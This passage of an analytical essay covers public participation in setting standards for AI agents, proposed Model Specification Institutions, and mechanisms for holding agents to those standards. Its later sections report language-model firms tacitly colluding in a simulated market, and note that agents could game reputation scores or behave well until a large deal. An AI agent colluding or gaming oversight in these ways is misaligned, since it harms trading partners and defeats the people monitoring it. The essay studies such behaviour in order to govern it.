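Scams do seem to have fallen sharply. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that fake celebrity advertisements dropped from more than 30,000 a week in May 2024 to fewer than 1,000, which the ministry attributed to AI scanning. The new law took effect during the same period, so we can't tell how much of the drop, if any, was due to the assembly. Other scam advertising has continued on a large scale. The ministry's *Ministry of Digital Affairs Strengthens Efforts to Combat Fraud at the Source* reports that Meta removed 10.9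 million scam advertisements in Taiwan between March 2024 and mid-July 2026.

### Whose views go missing

Readers can't easily correct a summary if they don't know what it leaves out. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), researchers had language models summarise 1,000 opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives. Every model was worse at representing opinions that participants themselves considered minority views than at representing the rest.

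The Habermas Machine represented minority views better, but it worked with about five people at a time, and dissenters could criticise the first draft. People who write to a consultation rarely see a draft summary, let alone get to object to it. The order of the comments can also affect what a model writes, according to evidence cited in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026).

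One safeguard against models rewording what participants said is to publish some of their comments verbatim. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) compares ways to choose a small set of comments that represents participants proportionally, though a small set can't cover every rare view.

There is less evidence about language. The Bertelsmann Stiftung lists uneven performance across languages as a risk but doesn't measure it. Finland had to adapt Polis to work adequately in Finnish before using it for a national consultation with more than 18,000 participants. Differences within a language may matter too. Computer Weekly quotes a warning from a report on the UK Department for Transport's consultation tool that a model may do worse on responses in poor English or slang. The UK government's evaluation of that tool tested whether it was less accurate for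 people with certain protected characteristics. This is a useful but indirect check on the effect of writing style, because people in the same demographic group can write very differently.

Distrust is difficult to measure among people who have already agreed to take part. In Taiwan, the share of participants who trusted the ministry rose from 59% to 68%, but that increase is weak evidence about the 198,000 or so people who didn't reply to the text message. The earlier study of AI-facilitated deliberation found that some people are put off before they start.

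### Who acts on the result?

Scholars have drawn opposite lessons from a dispute in the United States over how to allocate donated kidneys. Doctors, patients and donor families disagreed about what was fair, but eventually reached a formula that most of them could accept. Tessler and colleagues admire the result and say the only serious limitation was that the process took 20 years. They hope AI could make this kind of consultation much faster.

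The political scientists Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han, who say the negotiations lasted a decade, think the long argument helped make the compromise possible. The same people had to keep dealing with one another, which gave them enough common purpose to accept a formula that didn't fully satisfy everyone.

Farrell and Han argue that democracy depends on organised publics, meaning lasting groups that share a problem and can act on it together, such as parties, unions and movements. People work out what they want partly by belonging to such groups, so they don't arrive with finished opinions for an AI system to combine. Groups that lose a vote also have a reason to accept the result if they expect to compete again. An assembly that meets for a weekend and disbands can produce an excellent recommendation but leave no organised group to campaign for it.

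Their main example is ISAIAH, a coalition in Minnesota that includes churches, Islamic centres, childcare providers and rural groups. When the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, progressive Christians in the coalition were furious, while its Muslim members and some rural members supported the decision. The coalition could have split, but its organisers had been meeting for four hours every other Monday, and its leaders had years of practice in negotiating their differences. It stayed together, and the next year it helped to pass a large package of social legislation through a state senate with a one-vote majority. A statement of common ground on abortion would probably not have achieved this, since the members had to keep working together without one.

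A defender of assemblies can answer that organised publics leave people out. Someone who works nights and belongs to no union or church may have no group to speak for her, but she can be chosen for an assembly by lottery. Lobbies are organised publics too, and a consultation that draws only on them will favour those with the means to organise. Farrell and Han accept that publics can do harm, and cite the civic associations that helped the Nazis rise. Assemblies can also give parties and movements a proposal to campaign for, rather than replacing them.

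Hadfield and Weingast's boycott model supports another reply, because its buyers belong to no organisation and coordinate using only a public ruling. An assembly's standard for purchasing agents might work the same way if firms and customers knew about it and expected others to follow it. Farrell and Han could respond that the buyers keep dealing with the same seller and watching each other, a lasting relationship that a one-off assembly lacks.

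The two sides could also cooperate, because organised groups can use AI themselves. Farrell and Han suggest that the Habermas Machine might help a coalition find common purpose. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) tested a related idea with simulated lawmakers from six Swiss parties, based on their legislative records. It found that, on 12 proposals that went to a popular vote, AI-written statements generally covered more of a party's internal range of views than its press releases did. However, the simulated lawmakers did the rating, and parties often have good reasons not to advertise their disagreements in press releases.

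An experiment could help settle the dispute. Suppose 60 towns want a rule for purchasing agents. A third could hold an AI-assisted assembly, a third could fund local groups to negotiate a proposal, and the rest could do both. Researchers would follow the towns for several years, through at least one change of council. If Farrell and Han are right, the assembly-only towns would probably be the first to drop their rules when a powerful supplier objects, and few assembly participants would try to stop them. If the main obstacle is that councils don't know what residents want, those rules should last about as long as the others.

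A cheaper first step would be to check whether, in the more than 800 deliberative processes that the OECD has recorded since 1971, recommendations backed by an organised group were more likely to become policy. A correlation alone wouldn't show that the backing made the difference, because officials may be more willing to adopt popular proposals, which also attract organised support. In Taiwan, the share of participants who felt that their opinion mattered in their community rose by 17 points in one afternoon. Contacting the participants again would show how many have since joined a group, contacted an official or attended a meeting.

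## Who writes the standards that AI systems follow

A council can adopt an assembly's recommendations and still have little influence over how AI agents behave in its area. AI companies write documents, called model specifications or constitutions, that describe how their models should behave, and train the models to follow them. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* acknowledges that a small number of developers set the models' values and that the public has had little say. Anthropic and OpenAI have experimented with asking the public for input. Hadfield and her collaborators would go further and give the job of setting these values to a separate institution.

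### Anthropic asked for principles

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, recruited 1,002 US adults to vote on how a chatbot should behave. The sample matched the population on age, gender, income and region, except that the researchers screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI. Participants used a version of Polis to vote on short statements, and after 30 votes they could add their own.

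They submitted 1,127 statements. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and irrelevant ones, which left 275. One statement they removed as irrelevant was that the AI should report illegal activity, because no change to a constitution would give a chatbot a way to report anything. But an AI agent with an email account can report things, so whether an AI purchasing agent should tell the regulator about a forged safety certificate is now a practical question.

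Polis divided the participants into two opinion groups, A and B. To choose among the remaining statements, the researchers gave each one a score for "group-aware consensus":

consensus = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees).

Suppose three quarters of participants are in group A and the rest are in group B. One statement has the support of 98% of A and 70% of B, and another has 86% of each. The first is more popular overall, by 91% to 86%, but scores 0.69, while the second scores 0.74. The researchers' cut-off was about 0.72, so only the second would qualify.

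The researchers based the cut-off on Anthropic's existing constitution, which contained 95 distinct ideas. They took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95, because they thought training was more likely to work with a document of similar length. The agreement a statement needed therefore depended on the length of Anthropic's earlier document. A statement's score also depends on the number of groups. With 90% support in every group, a statement scores 0.81 if there are two groups and 0.59 if there are five.

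The researchers merged similar statements, reworded them as instructions and trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. About half the ideas in the public constitution were also in Anthropic's. The public one put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

The two models did about equally well on tests of mathematics and general knowledge, and human raters found them about equally helpful. The raters slightly favoured the standard model on harmlessness, by a margin equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons. The public model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a common test. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the standard model refused to answer.

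The public model's answers were also slightly less representative of Americans' political opinions, by 2 to 3 percentage points for every ideological group. Huang and colleagues think this was because the model declined to give an opinion more often. Participants had asked for an impartial model, not one that shared their politics, so this isn't necessarily a failure. But the researchers could not directly measure how closely either model followed its constitution.

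### OpenAI asked about cases

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an exercise in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible responses to each of a set of prompts on sensitive subjects and explained their choices. Participants didn't have to read OpenAI's Model Spec. OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same responses according to the Spec and compared its rankings with the participants'. They agreed about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

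OpenAI tried two ways of turning disagreements into amendments. In the automated version, a reasoning model drafted changes to the Spec and kept those that brought the Spec-based rankings closer to people's. In the other, a researcher drafted changes after reading the feedback, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. In one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want the model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated version missed. The automated version can handle far more feedback, but it is partly circular because a model's reading of the Spec determines both where the disagreements are and which amendments fix them. Another model might therefore produce different amendments.

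Concrete cases can reveal disagreements that general principles hide. On the median statement in Anthropic's exercise, "agree" and "disagree" votes were 75 percentage points apart, which suggests that most of the principles were uncontroversial. OpenAI's participants reacted to actual responses, which showed more precisely where they objected. However, they judged each prompt in isolation, so someone could prefer a permissive answer about erotica without considering how the same rule would affect children.

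The companies made the final decisions. Anthropic's participants voted on principles but not on whether Anthropic would use them in its products. OpenAI reviewed the proposals internally against safety policy, planned product changes and practical constraints, then adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. It says that changes to the most authoritative parts of the Spec are the least likely to be adopted. OpenAI didn't ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant. It reported changes to the document but did not report measurements of how these affected its models.

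A company has some good reasons to keep control. For example, participants ranking individual answers couldn't tell whether a permissive rule would make mass political manipulation easier. But they couldn't overrule the company if its reasons were bad.

As of late 2026, OpenAI still writes the Model Spec and decides what goes in it. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes earlier pilot studies with about 1,000 people, and *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents exercises like collective alignment as a continuing investment.

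### The parts of a Model Specification Institution

Hadfield and her collaborators object that in exercises like these, the developer picks the participants. In a Model Specification Institution (MSI), democratic procedures would determine who takes part, much as the law governs how courts choose jurors. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have built a complete MSI, but the example of the purchasing agents can illustrate how its parts might work together.

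Suppose a retailers' trade association sets up an assembly to decide how its members' AI agents should respond to political pressure. It first needs a rule for choosing who sits on the assembly. A panel of only retailers would be easy to assemble, but it would exclude suppliers, who have the most to lose from a bad standard. The association's charter could instead reserve a third of the seats each for retailers, suppliers and customers, with members drawn by lottery from each group. Hadfield and her collaborators would also allow for expert panels, juries and oversight boards. For example, an assembly might settle general principles while lawyers check the drafting and juries decide individual cases.

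The panel then deliberates about the official's message. The re-election version would be easy to decide. For the allegation that workers were treated unfairly, the panel would want to know whether a court had ruled and whether the labour regulations themselves were controversial. If the supplier had insulted a wealthy resident, the panel would have to decide whether the insult broke a norm of civility, or whether punishing it would give rich people a protection that others lack.

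Its conclusions go into a specification document, perhaps as a general rule such as "Agents must not change suppliers in response to political pressure." For cases the rule doesn't settle, the MSI would publish authoritative examples, each with a situation, a possible action and a verdict.

Small juries would make these verdicts unreliable in close cases. Suppose 60% of eligible jurors think an agent may drop a supplier when several workers have publicly accused it of abuse. If jurors vote according to their initial opinions, a random jury of 11 will side with the majority view about 75% of the time, and two such juries will contradict each other in about 37% of cases. A jury of 101 would side with the majority view about 98% of the time. An MSI would need large juries for close questions, or a rule that the first verdict stands until somebody formally reopens it, as with precedent in a court.

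The examples can also train a reward model to score actions in situations that no jury has considered. Developers could use the reward model to train agents, and if the MSI published it, suppliers could check how it scored a decision. But a reward model can learn the wrong pattern from its examples. If officials' allegations happened to be true in most of them, it might learn to score such allegations as true. The document, the examples and the reward model could therefore conflict, and the MSI should say in advance which takes priority. The document and the verdicts should probably prevail, because people deliberated about them, whereas the reward model's scores are only predictions.

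Revision has to cover all of these parts. Suppose a new law makes suppliers publish the results of labour inspections. The panel might then decide that an agent should check those results before acting on an allegation. It would have to amend the document, find earlier examples that no longer fit, and get somebody to retrain the reward model. Agents trained on the old version would still be in use, so each standard would need a version number and an effective date. An MSI could also answer agents' live queries about unforeseen cases.

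### A trade association or a state body?

A government could set up an MSI as well. The two kinds of body would suit different subjects:

| | Trade association | State body |
|---|---|---|
| **Who has to follow it** | Retailers that join | Every firm the law covers |
| **Who sets the selection rules** | The association's charter | A statute |
| **Suitable subject** | Political pressure on retailers | Court orders, bribery, false reports to regulators |
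| **Likely bias** | Towards retailers | Towards the government of the day |

A retailer might join the association's MSI to reassure suppliers, or because joining was cheaper than supervising its agents itself, but it could also decline. The association would have an advantage over a state body in the case of the official's message, because the state body's budget might depend on the official's political allies.

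The association would be less suitable where retailers share an interest in behaving badly. Suppose a small supplier has won a small-claims judgment against the retailer for unpaid bills and wants the money before it delivers more. The association would have an incentive to let agents delay payment. A state could require agents to respect valid court orders, just as it requires banks to keep adequate capital. It could also run a service that confirms whether an order exists.

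State bodies could also help AI systems weigh uncertain evidence. For example, many people on social media might accuse a long-standing supplier of not paying its taxes, or a lower court might find it guilty of this. Lawyers licensed by the state could write examples showing how much weight each kind of evidence deserves, and representative juries could handle cases where the law refers to community standards.

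Sometimes the right ruling would be to let each firm decide. If a supplier's salesperson sends emails disparaging a racial group, one community may want agents to stop dealing with the supplier, while another may think the salesperson's opinions are irrelevant to a purchase. The association could adopt either view or leave the choice to each retailer. Whatever it chose, it would have to be careful, because competition law often restricts what rival buyers can agree about refusing to deal with someone.

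### Rules, decided cases and explained values

The association could write down its conclusion about political pressure as a rule, a set of decided cases, or an explained value. The rule might be "Don't stop buying from a supplier because an official asks you to." The cases might establish that an agent mustn't drop a supplier for opposing an official but may pause purchases when the official passes on a genuine safety warning. The explained value might be "Suppliers should be able to take part in politics without losing business, because elections depend on people being able to oppose those in power."

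Now the official asks the retailer to start buying from a campaign donor. The rule covers only decisions to stop buying. The decided cases are similar, but none involves a favour. The explanation applies fairly directly, since a supplier that sees donors getting contracts will also hesitate to support the opposition.

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue for recording values in something like this last form. They worry that institutions distort what people care about. For example, a user's wish for meaningful connection becomes an engagement metric for a recommendation system, then a count of daily users for the company, then quarterly revenue for investors. They want AI systems and institutions to adopt better representations of value together, so that less of what people care about is lost at each step.

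Proponents of "thick models of value" criticise preference rankings for leaving out reasons. Someone who ranks their career above their relationships may be ambitious or may be giving in to pressure, and the ranking is the same in both cases. The proponents also criticise plain text, including constitutional AI and OpenAI's Model Spec, because it has no fixed structure for reasoning about values. They argue that vague principles let political slogans pass for values and need constant patching as new situations arise. Thick models of value are structured formats that record what a value consists of, what justifies it and how it relates to other values. Proponents compare them to a grammar, which constrains how people form sentences without determining what they say.

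Edelman and colleagues make a stronger case against rankings than against text, because writers can put reasons into a document and a capable model can use them. The researchers acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical and have few implementations, so it isn't clear how much a special format would add to a well-written explanation.

Explanations also have drawbacks. People often agree on a rule for different reasons. Some panel members might oppose political pressure because they care about free speech, and others because they don't want officials interfering in markets. They could approve the rule in an afternoon but argue for weeks about the explanation. Explanations also leave more room for interpretation. Two firms might disagree about whether the explanation about elections prevents a retailer from dropping a supplier whose politics have provoked a customer boycott.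 If so, they can't rely on each other to enforce it.

The best standard would probably combine rules, decided cases and reasons. Rules are good for common situations where everyone needs to know what others will do, and decided cases help at the boundaries of a rule. Reasons are most useful when no rule or case applies. OpenAI already describes its Spec as covering both background values and explicit rules. An MSI could publish more than one reason for the same rule, as long as it said which should prevail when they conflict.

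### Why not just follow the law?

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argued in 2025 for "law-following AI", meaning agents that refuse to break the law even when the people they work for tell them to. This approach needs no new rule-making body because legislatures already pass laws, courts already interpret them, and both have procedures for revising their decisions.

Existing law would settle several of the purchasing agent's problems. For example, a supplier that has delivered late might offer to send cryptocurrency to the agent's own wallet in exchange for a new contract, or to tell a regulator, falsely, that a competing retailer sells unsafe products. The agent can refuse both offers without waiting for an assembly to meet.

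The law helps less where it leaves people free to choose. It may forbid the official to threaten the retailer, but in many places it would let the retailer drop a supplier for almost any reason, including the supplier's politics. An agent that obeys the law could therefore still help an official punish opponents. Hadfield and her collaborators think law-following AI is worth pursuing, but they point out that an agent would still have to predict how courts would fill the law's gaps.

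It makes sense to start with the law and use an MSI for what remains. This would keep the institution's workload small and reduce the risk that it contradicts a court. It would also give a state MSI the modest first task of helping agents find out what the law already requires. O'Keefe's approach is weakest where the law is unjust or where the laws of two countries conflict, but an MSI created by one of those countries would have the same difficulty.

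### Snohomish County's assembly

Snohomish County, in Washington State, tested part of this process in 2026, when randomly selected residents wrote recommendations for how the county government should use AI. The idea came partly from news reports about local governments' use of AI, which included city staff using ChatGPT to answer residents' emails and draft policy (Sanford, 2026, *Cascade PBS reporting prompts "Civic Assembly" in Snohomish County*).

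The organisers posted 15,000 letters. They also delivered about 250 by hand to social services and care providers to reach people without a permanent address, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*. National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* reports that 40 residents began work in May. They met over three weekends and received $500 each and free childcare. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) reports that they heard from experts, reviewed a list of the AI tools the county already used, and acted out scenes such as a 911 caller struggling with an automated operator.

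New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* reports that 35 of more than 50 recommendations reached the 80% support needed to pass. Among other things, the residents wanted humans to make all final decisions and staff to disclose when they use AI to answer emails. One proposal, to use AI as a tool for employees and not to replace whole departments, failed with 79%. Forty voters could not have produced that figure, since 31 votes would be 77.5% and 32 would be 80%. KNKX counted 29 members, and 23 of 29 is 79%, so some of the original 40 had probably left by then and the proposal probably failed by one vote.

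These recommendations are instructions to officials, and an MSI would have to make them more specific before anyone could train or test a model on them. For example, the county uses a tool called Cora to suggest questions for 911 operators to ask, and it is unclear whether influencing the next question counts as making a decision. Some residents wanted the county to stop using any system with an error rate above 15%, and others preferred 5%, but either limit depends on what counts as an error. The assembly also recommended a permanent oversight board of independent experts, residents and county employees, which could answer such questions as they arose. One assembly member said the board should classify systems by risk and plan audits.

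The county council had passed a resolution in advance supporting the assembly and agreed to respond to its proposals. Residents presented their report on 8 July 2026, and Richmond (2026) reported the council's recognition of their work the following week in *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI*. Council members told KNKX they would consider turning the recommendations into law, but it is unclear whether they have adopted any since. The National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly* names FIDE North America as the evaluator of the process, but FIDE also advised on its design, so a second evaluation by someone else would be useful.

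### Cost, speed and capture

Paying participants need not be the main obstacle. Mehr Demokratie puts the Snohomish assembly at about 40 hours, so the payment came to roughly $12.50 an hour. If the retailers' MSI wanted verdicts on 2,000 cases, each from 11 jurors who spent ten minutes on it, the work would take about 3,700 hours and cost about $46,000 at the same rate. Using 101 jurors for the 200 closest cases would nearly double that cost. Recruitment, staff and legal advice would add a lot more. A national association could probably still afford the total, but a small town probably couldn't and might do better to adopt another body's standard and amend it.

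Speed is a bigger problem. Eleven months passed between the news reports of August 2025 and the Snohomish residents' presentation to the council, which still had to decide what to do. Developers can release several new models in that time. An MSI could revise its general document once a year and issue verdicts on new cases every week. The weekly verdicts might gradually depart from what the assembly intended, so the annual review would need to examine them too.

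Random selection makes it harder for organised interests to choose the members, but they can still influence what the members discuss. One Snohomish participant, Jessica Rhodes, complained that facilitators kept steering the group away from the environmental effects of data centres. The facilitators said they had to protect everyone's time and focus on what the county directly controls. Rhodes and a few others wrote their own recommendations, which went into an appendix. The speakers included AI company leaders. No county employees spoke, because the county executive wanted to protect the assembly's independence. Each of these choices could have been a way to capture the process, though none of this shows that anyone did.

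The choice of examples would be especially vulnerable in the retailers' MSI because large retailers have the staff to submit hundreds of cases. A reward model trained mostly on those cases would learn little about the problems of small suppliers. The MSI could instead draw cases at random from all members' purchasing records and set aside a share for suppliers to submit. It could also publish the source of each case so that outsiders could look for patterns in where the cases came from.

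### Rival bodies and the first authorisation

If a second association started its own MSI, retailers could join whichever was more lenient. They might instead choose the stricter one if suppliers preferred to deal with retailers that followed it. Rival rulings could also split any boycott of firms that break the rules. A state could limit the damage by setting a minimum standard and letting associations compete above it.

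Developers also compete to set the standards that AI systems follow. An association can put its standard in the instructions that retailers give their agents, or pay for extra training. But if the standard conflicts with the developer's own specification, the model will usually follow the specification, because it shaped the model and the developer controls later updates. An MSI could change this only if developers agreed to follow it or a law made them, and a law may not reach a developer in another country.

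Somebody also has to authorise the first MSI. Democratic procedures are supposed to determine who takes part, but somebody must choose those procedures before there are any participants. A legislature can do this by statute, as it does for juries. Snohomish County took a simpler approach, with an elected council backing the assembly but keeping the power to ignore it. An association's founders can bind themselves by contract, but the suppliers whose business depends on the standard may never have consented.

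No elected body has authority over a model that people use all over the world. The campaign Citizens' Track on AI wants community assemblies to have a central place in international AI governance, but in September 2026 it was still designing a toolkit for running them. The founders of an MSI could at least keep their choices from becoming permanent by default, for example by writing a charter that expires after two years unless retailers, suppliers and customers each vote to renew it.

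## How a running AI agent consults the standards and is held to them

A standard for purchasing agents is useful only if agents consult it at the right moment and somebody can tell when they don't. In *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix* (2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Hadfield, Rakshit Trivedi and Dylan Hadfield-Menell propose letting agents query an MSI while they work. They leave most of the details open, but the official's allegation that a supplier treats its workers unfairly can show what the system would have to do.

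### From a doubt to a recorded decision

Suppose the message arrives as the agent is about to renew the supplier's contract. The agent first has to notice that the case is doubtful. In principle, it should ask for a ruling whenever

(chance of being wrong) × (cost of the mistake) > cost of asking.

If wrongly dropping the supplier would do $20,000 of damage and a query costs $5, the agent should ask unless it is more than 99.97% sure. An agent will ask too rarely if it counts only the damage to its own retailer or if it is overconfident. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) warns that models' confidence often doesn't match their accuracy. The MSI could therefore list events that always require a query, such as a message from a public official about a particular supplier.

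The agent then has to find the body with jurisdiction. *Normative Modules* tested one way to do this in a simulated farming village, where chieftains announced which fruit everyone should harvest. The villagers all followed the same chieftain and criticised anyone who didn't. A newcomer running on GPT-4 gave each chieftain a weight, which fell whenever that chieftain's announcements failed to predict the criticism. The newcomer harvested the right fruit at least 90% of the time, while an agent without this module often didn't. In another version, the villagers ignored the only chieftain. The newcomer learned to ignore her too, as long as there were enough villagers to criticise it.

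This method finds the body that a community obeys, which may not be the one it should obey. If most retailers ignored small-claims judgments, the agent would learn to ignore them too. For legal questions, the agent needs a published list of which court or regulator covers which subject and place.

If the agent settles on the retailers' association, it sends the association's MSI the supplier's record, the options it is considering and the official's original message. A summary wouldn't be enough, because the MSI could rule differently on "the supplier broke labour law" and "a politician says the supplier broke labour law". The MSI should also link repeated queries about the same case. Otherwise, a retailer could have its agent rephrase the question until the retailer got the answer it wanted.

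The MSI can refer the question to a human jury or predict what a jury would decide. If a jury needs two days, the agent can keep existing orders going and postpone the renewal. Suppose the ruling is that agents must not drop a supplier because of an official's unproven allegation, but may ask the supplier to respond and may check public inspection records. The agent does both, finds nothing wrong and renews the contract. It records the message, the query, the ruling, whether people or a model made it, and what the agent did, so that someone can challenge the decision later.

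### Checking predicted verdicts against real ones

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes a model trained on many people's judgments to predict how each of them would judge a new case. The user specifies the jury's makeup. The system repeatedly draws juries that match it, averages each jury's predicted judgments, and reports the median of those averages.

The make-up of the jury can decide the result. Suppose 25% of retailers, 75% of suppliers and 75% of customers would forbid the agent to drop the supplier. A jury drawn equally from the three groups would lean towards forbidding it, by 58% to 42%, while a jury made up only of retailers would allow it.

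Real jurors also discuss the case, and simulated discussions probably can't replace this. *CyberJurors* (2026) describes simulated jurors who discuss e-commerce disputes over several rounds, guided by norms drawn from past verdicts. But when *12 Angry AI Agents* (2026) re-created the jury room from *12 Angry Men*, the most common result was a hung jury, because the other jurors didn't respond to the dissenter. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* found too much agreement instead. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) found that people disagree with one another on legal questions much more than models do. An MSI therefore shouldn't take agreement among several models as evidence that a human jury would agree.

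A single comparison can't show whether a predictor is reliable. In a mock trial described in UNC's *AI jury finds teen not guilty* (2025), three AI systems acquitted a defendant whom a judge had convicted in the real case, but we can't tell from that who was right. An MSI would therefore need to keep sending a sample of its cases to human juries.

It would also have to choose the sample carefully. Suppose it issues 10,000 predicted rulings a month, and the model is confident about 9,000 of them and doubtful about the rest. The MSI sends 100 of each kind to juries, which disagree with 4 of the confident rulings and 30 of the doubtful ones. That is 17% of the sample, but confident rulings are much more common, so the estimated overall error rate is

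0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 30% = 6.6%.

About 360 of the roughly 660 errors a month are in the model's high-confidence rulings, so an MSI that checked only low-confidence rulings would miss them.

*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) offers a method for monitoring errors continuously that allows for repeated checking. An ordinary confidence interval assumes a sample size fixed in advance, so an MSI that used one to check the figures every day would get too many false alarms. In one test, having people label the cases on which AI judges disagreed worked markedly worse than having them label randomly chosen cases, while a learned rule for choosing cases needed about 10% fewer human labels than random choice. Random choice therefore seems a good default.

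Real verdicts are an imperfect standard too. In the earlier example of jurors split 60–40, even a model that always predicted the majority view would match a jury of 11 only about 75% of the time. That score would be excellent on close cases but poor on easy ones. An MSI should have the model predict the vote split, so that cases needing a larger jury can be identified.

### When two bodies disagree

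Now suppose labour inspectors have opened an inquiry into the supplier. A state MSI requires agents to pause purchases during an inquiry, but the association forbids them to pause until someone proves the allegation. The agent can't satisfy both bodies. If the association merely allowed agents to keep buying, the agent could satisfy both by pausing.

One solution is to rank the sources of norms. *Springdrift* (2026) describes agent software with a 14-level ranking that puts ethical norms at the top, legal ones next and aesthetic ones much lower. In one example, a user asks the agent to send a client a report that the agent's operator hasn't reviewed. The agent refuses because the operator's authority over reports counts as a legal requirement and outranks the request. However, the operator writes the ranking, so a retailer operating such an agent could label its wish to delay paying a supplier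 as a legal requirement. Someone independent should therefore assign the labels.

In the supplier's case, a ranking would put the state's legal requirement above the association's rule, but it wouldn't help if two countries' laws conflicted. *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (2025) proposes deciding before an agent runs which conflicting norms it should keep, change or drop. This only helps with conflicts somebody has foreseen. In other conflicts, the agent should probably choose the option that is easiest to reverse and refer the case to a person. According to *Agentifying Agentic AI* (2025), most current agents have no explicit way to resolve conflicts.

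### Certificates, registries, reputations and lists

The agent also needs to know that it is dealing with the real MSI and with the supplier's real agent. Hadfield and her collaborators suggest adapting tools that already exist for people and websites:

| | Present use | Proposed use | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Certificates** | Confirm a website's identity | Confirm an agent's identity and that it passed tests of its behaviour | The operator changes the agent after the test |
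| **Registries** | List companies and who is responsible for them | List agents, with their training and compliance records | The operator registers a new agent after each offence |
| **Reputation records** | Show buyers' and sellers' ratings on online marketplaces | Show how an agent has behaved over time | Rivals post false ratings, or an agent behaves well until a large deal comes along |
| **Lists of prohibited material** | Let platforms detect known images of child sexual abuse by their digital fingerprints | Let agents detect other illegal or disapproved material | Altered copies escape detection, or the list's owner adds lawful material |

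Website certificates have a narrow purpose, and the organisations that issue them don't currently test behaviour. Hadfield and her collaborators would add a check that a running agent still matches its certificate. This could detect a change to the model, but even an unchanged model can behave differently in untested situations.

A reputation score can hide serious misconduct. Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, gave each agent in a simulated market a score that changed after every trade:

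new score = 0.9 × old score + 0.1 × latest result,

where the result was 1 for an honest trade and 0 for cheating. An agent with a perfect score that cheats once drops to 0.9, and nine honest trades later it is back to 0.96. The formula ignores the size of the deal, so the agent could cheat on a $1 million order and repair its score with nine orders of stationery. Weighting trades by their value would help. So would attaching the score to the operator, who can't be replaced as easily as an agent.

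Lists work best when people already agree that specific material is unacceptable. Hadfield and her collaborators suggest that parents and teachers could use a list to control which materials AI tutors draw on. But parents often disagree about school materials, so somebody would still have to decide what went on the list.

### Putting enforcement outside the model

An agent could have access to all these tools and still ignore a ruling. *Institutional AI*, a framework from January 2026, would therefore put enforcement outside the model. It would use a governance graph, a public diagram of the statuses an agent can have, such as active, warned, fined or suspended. The graph specifies what evidence changes an agent's status, what penalties apply and how the agent can regain good standing. A program called the Oracle checks public data for violations, and another called the Controller applies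 the penalties. The Controller makes only the changes that the published rules allow, and logs them.

The framework doesn't assume that agents care about the rules, only that they respond to penalties. Its condition for deterring collusion is

p × S ≥ Δπ,

where p is the chance of a penalty, S is its expected cost and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. If collusion is worth an extra $500 and the chance of a penalty is one in four, the penalty has to cost at least $2,000.

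The researchers argue that verifying one set of rules is easier than checking how every pair of agents will interact. A hundred agents, for example, form 4,950 pairs. But this advantage holds only if the Oracle's signals capture the harms that matter, and regulators would have to recheck the rules whenever agents found a loophole.

### Fines in a simulated market

The companion experiment, also called *Institutional AI*, tested the idea in a Cournot market, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. There were two firms and two products, and each product's price was

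P = α − Q/β,

where Q is its total output and α and β are constants. Language models ran the firms. They could see past prices and quantities but couldn't send each other messages. Firms in this kind of market can still collude by dividing it up, with each making mostly one product and leaving the other to its rival.

The researchers used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, pairing each model with itself and with each of the others. They ran each of the six pairings 15 times under each of three regimes, for 90 runs per regime. The first regime had no governance. In the second, the prompt contained a written prohibition on collusion, market division and restricting output. In the third, a governance graph imposed warnings, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profits (with a $200 minimum), and finally suspension.

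They measured collusion by concentration and specialisation. Concentration is the sum of the firms' squared market shares for a product. It is 0.5 if they split the market equally, 0.68 if they split it 80–20 and 1 if one firm has all of it. Specialisation is the standard deviation of a firm's output across the two products, divided by the mean. It is 0 for a firm that makes equal amounts of both and 1 for a firm that makes only one. Firms with different costs may specialise somewhat without colluding, so they calculated how far each measure exceeded its level in the Cournot–Nash equilibrium, where each firm independently chooses its best response to the other's output. An excess of 0.5 means 50% above that level. They then combined the two measures into tiers from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe).

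| Average per run, unless stated | No governance | Written prohibition | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Share of runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Excess concentration | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Excess specialisation (higher of the two firms) | 1.37 | 1.25 | 0.27 |
| Total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

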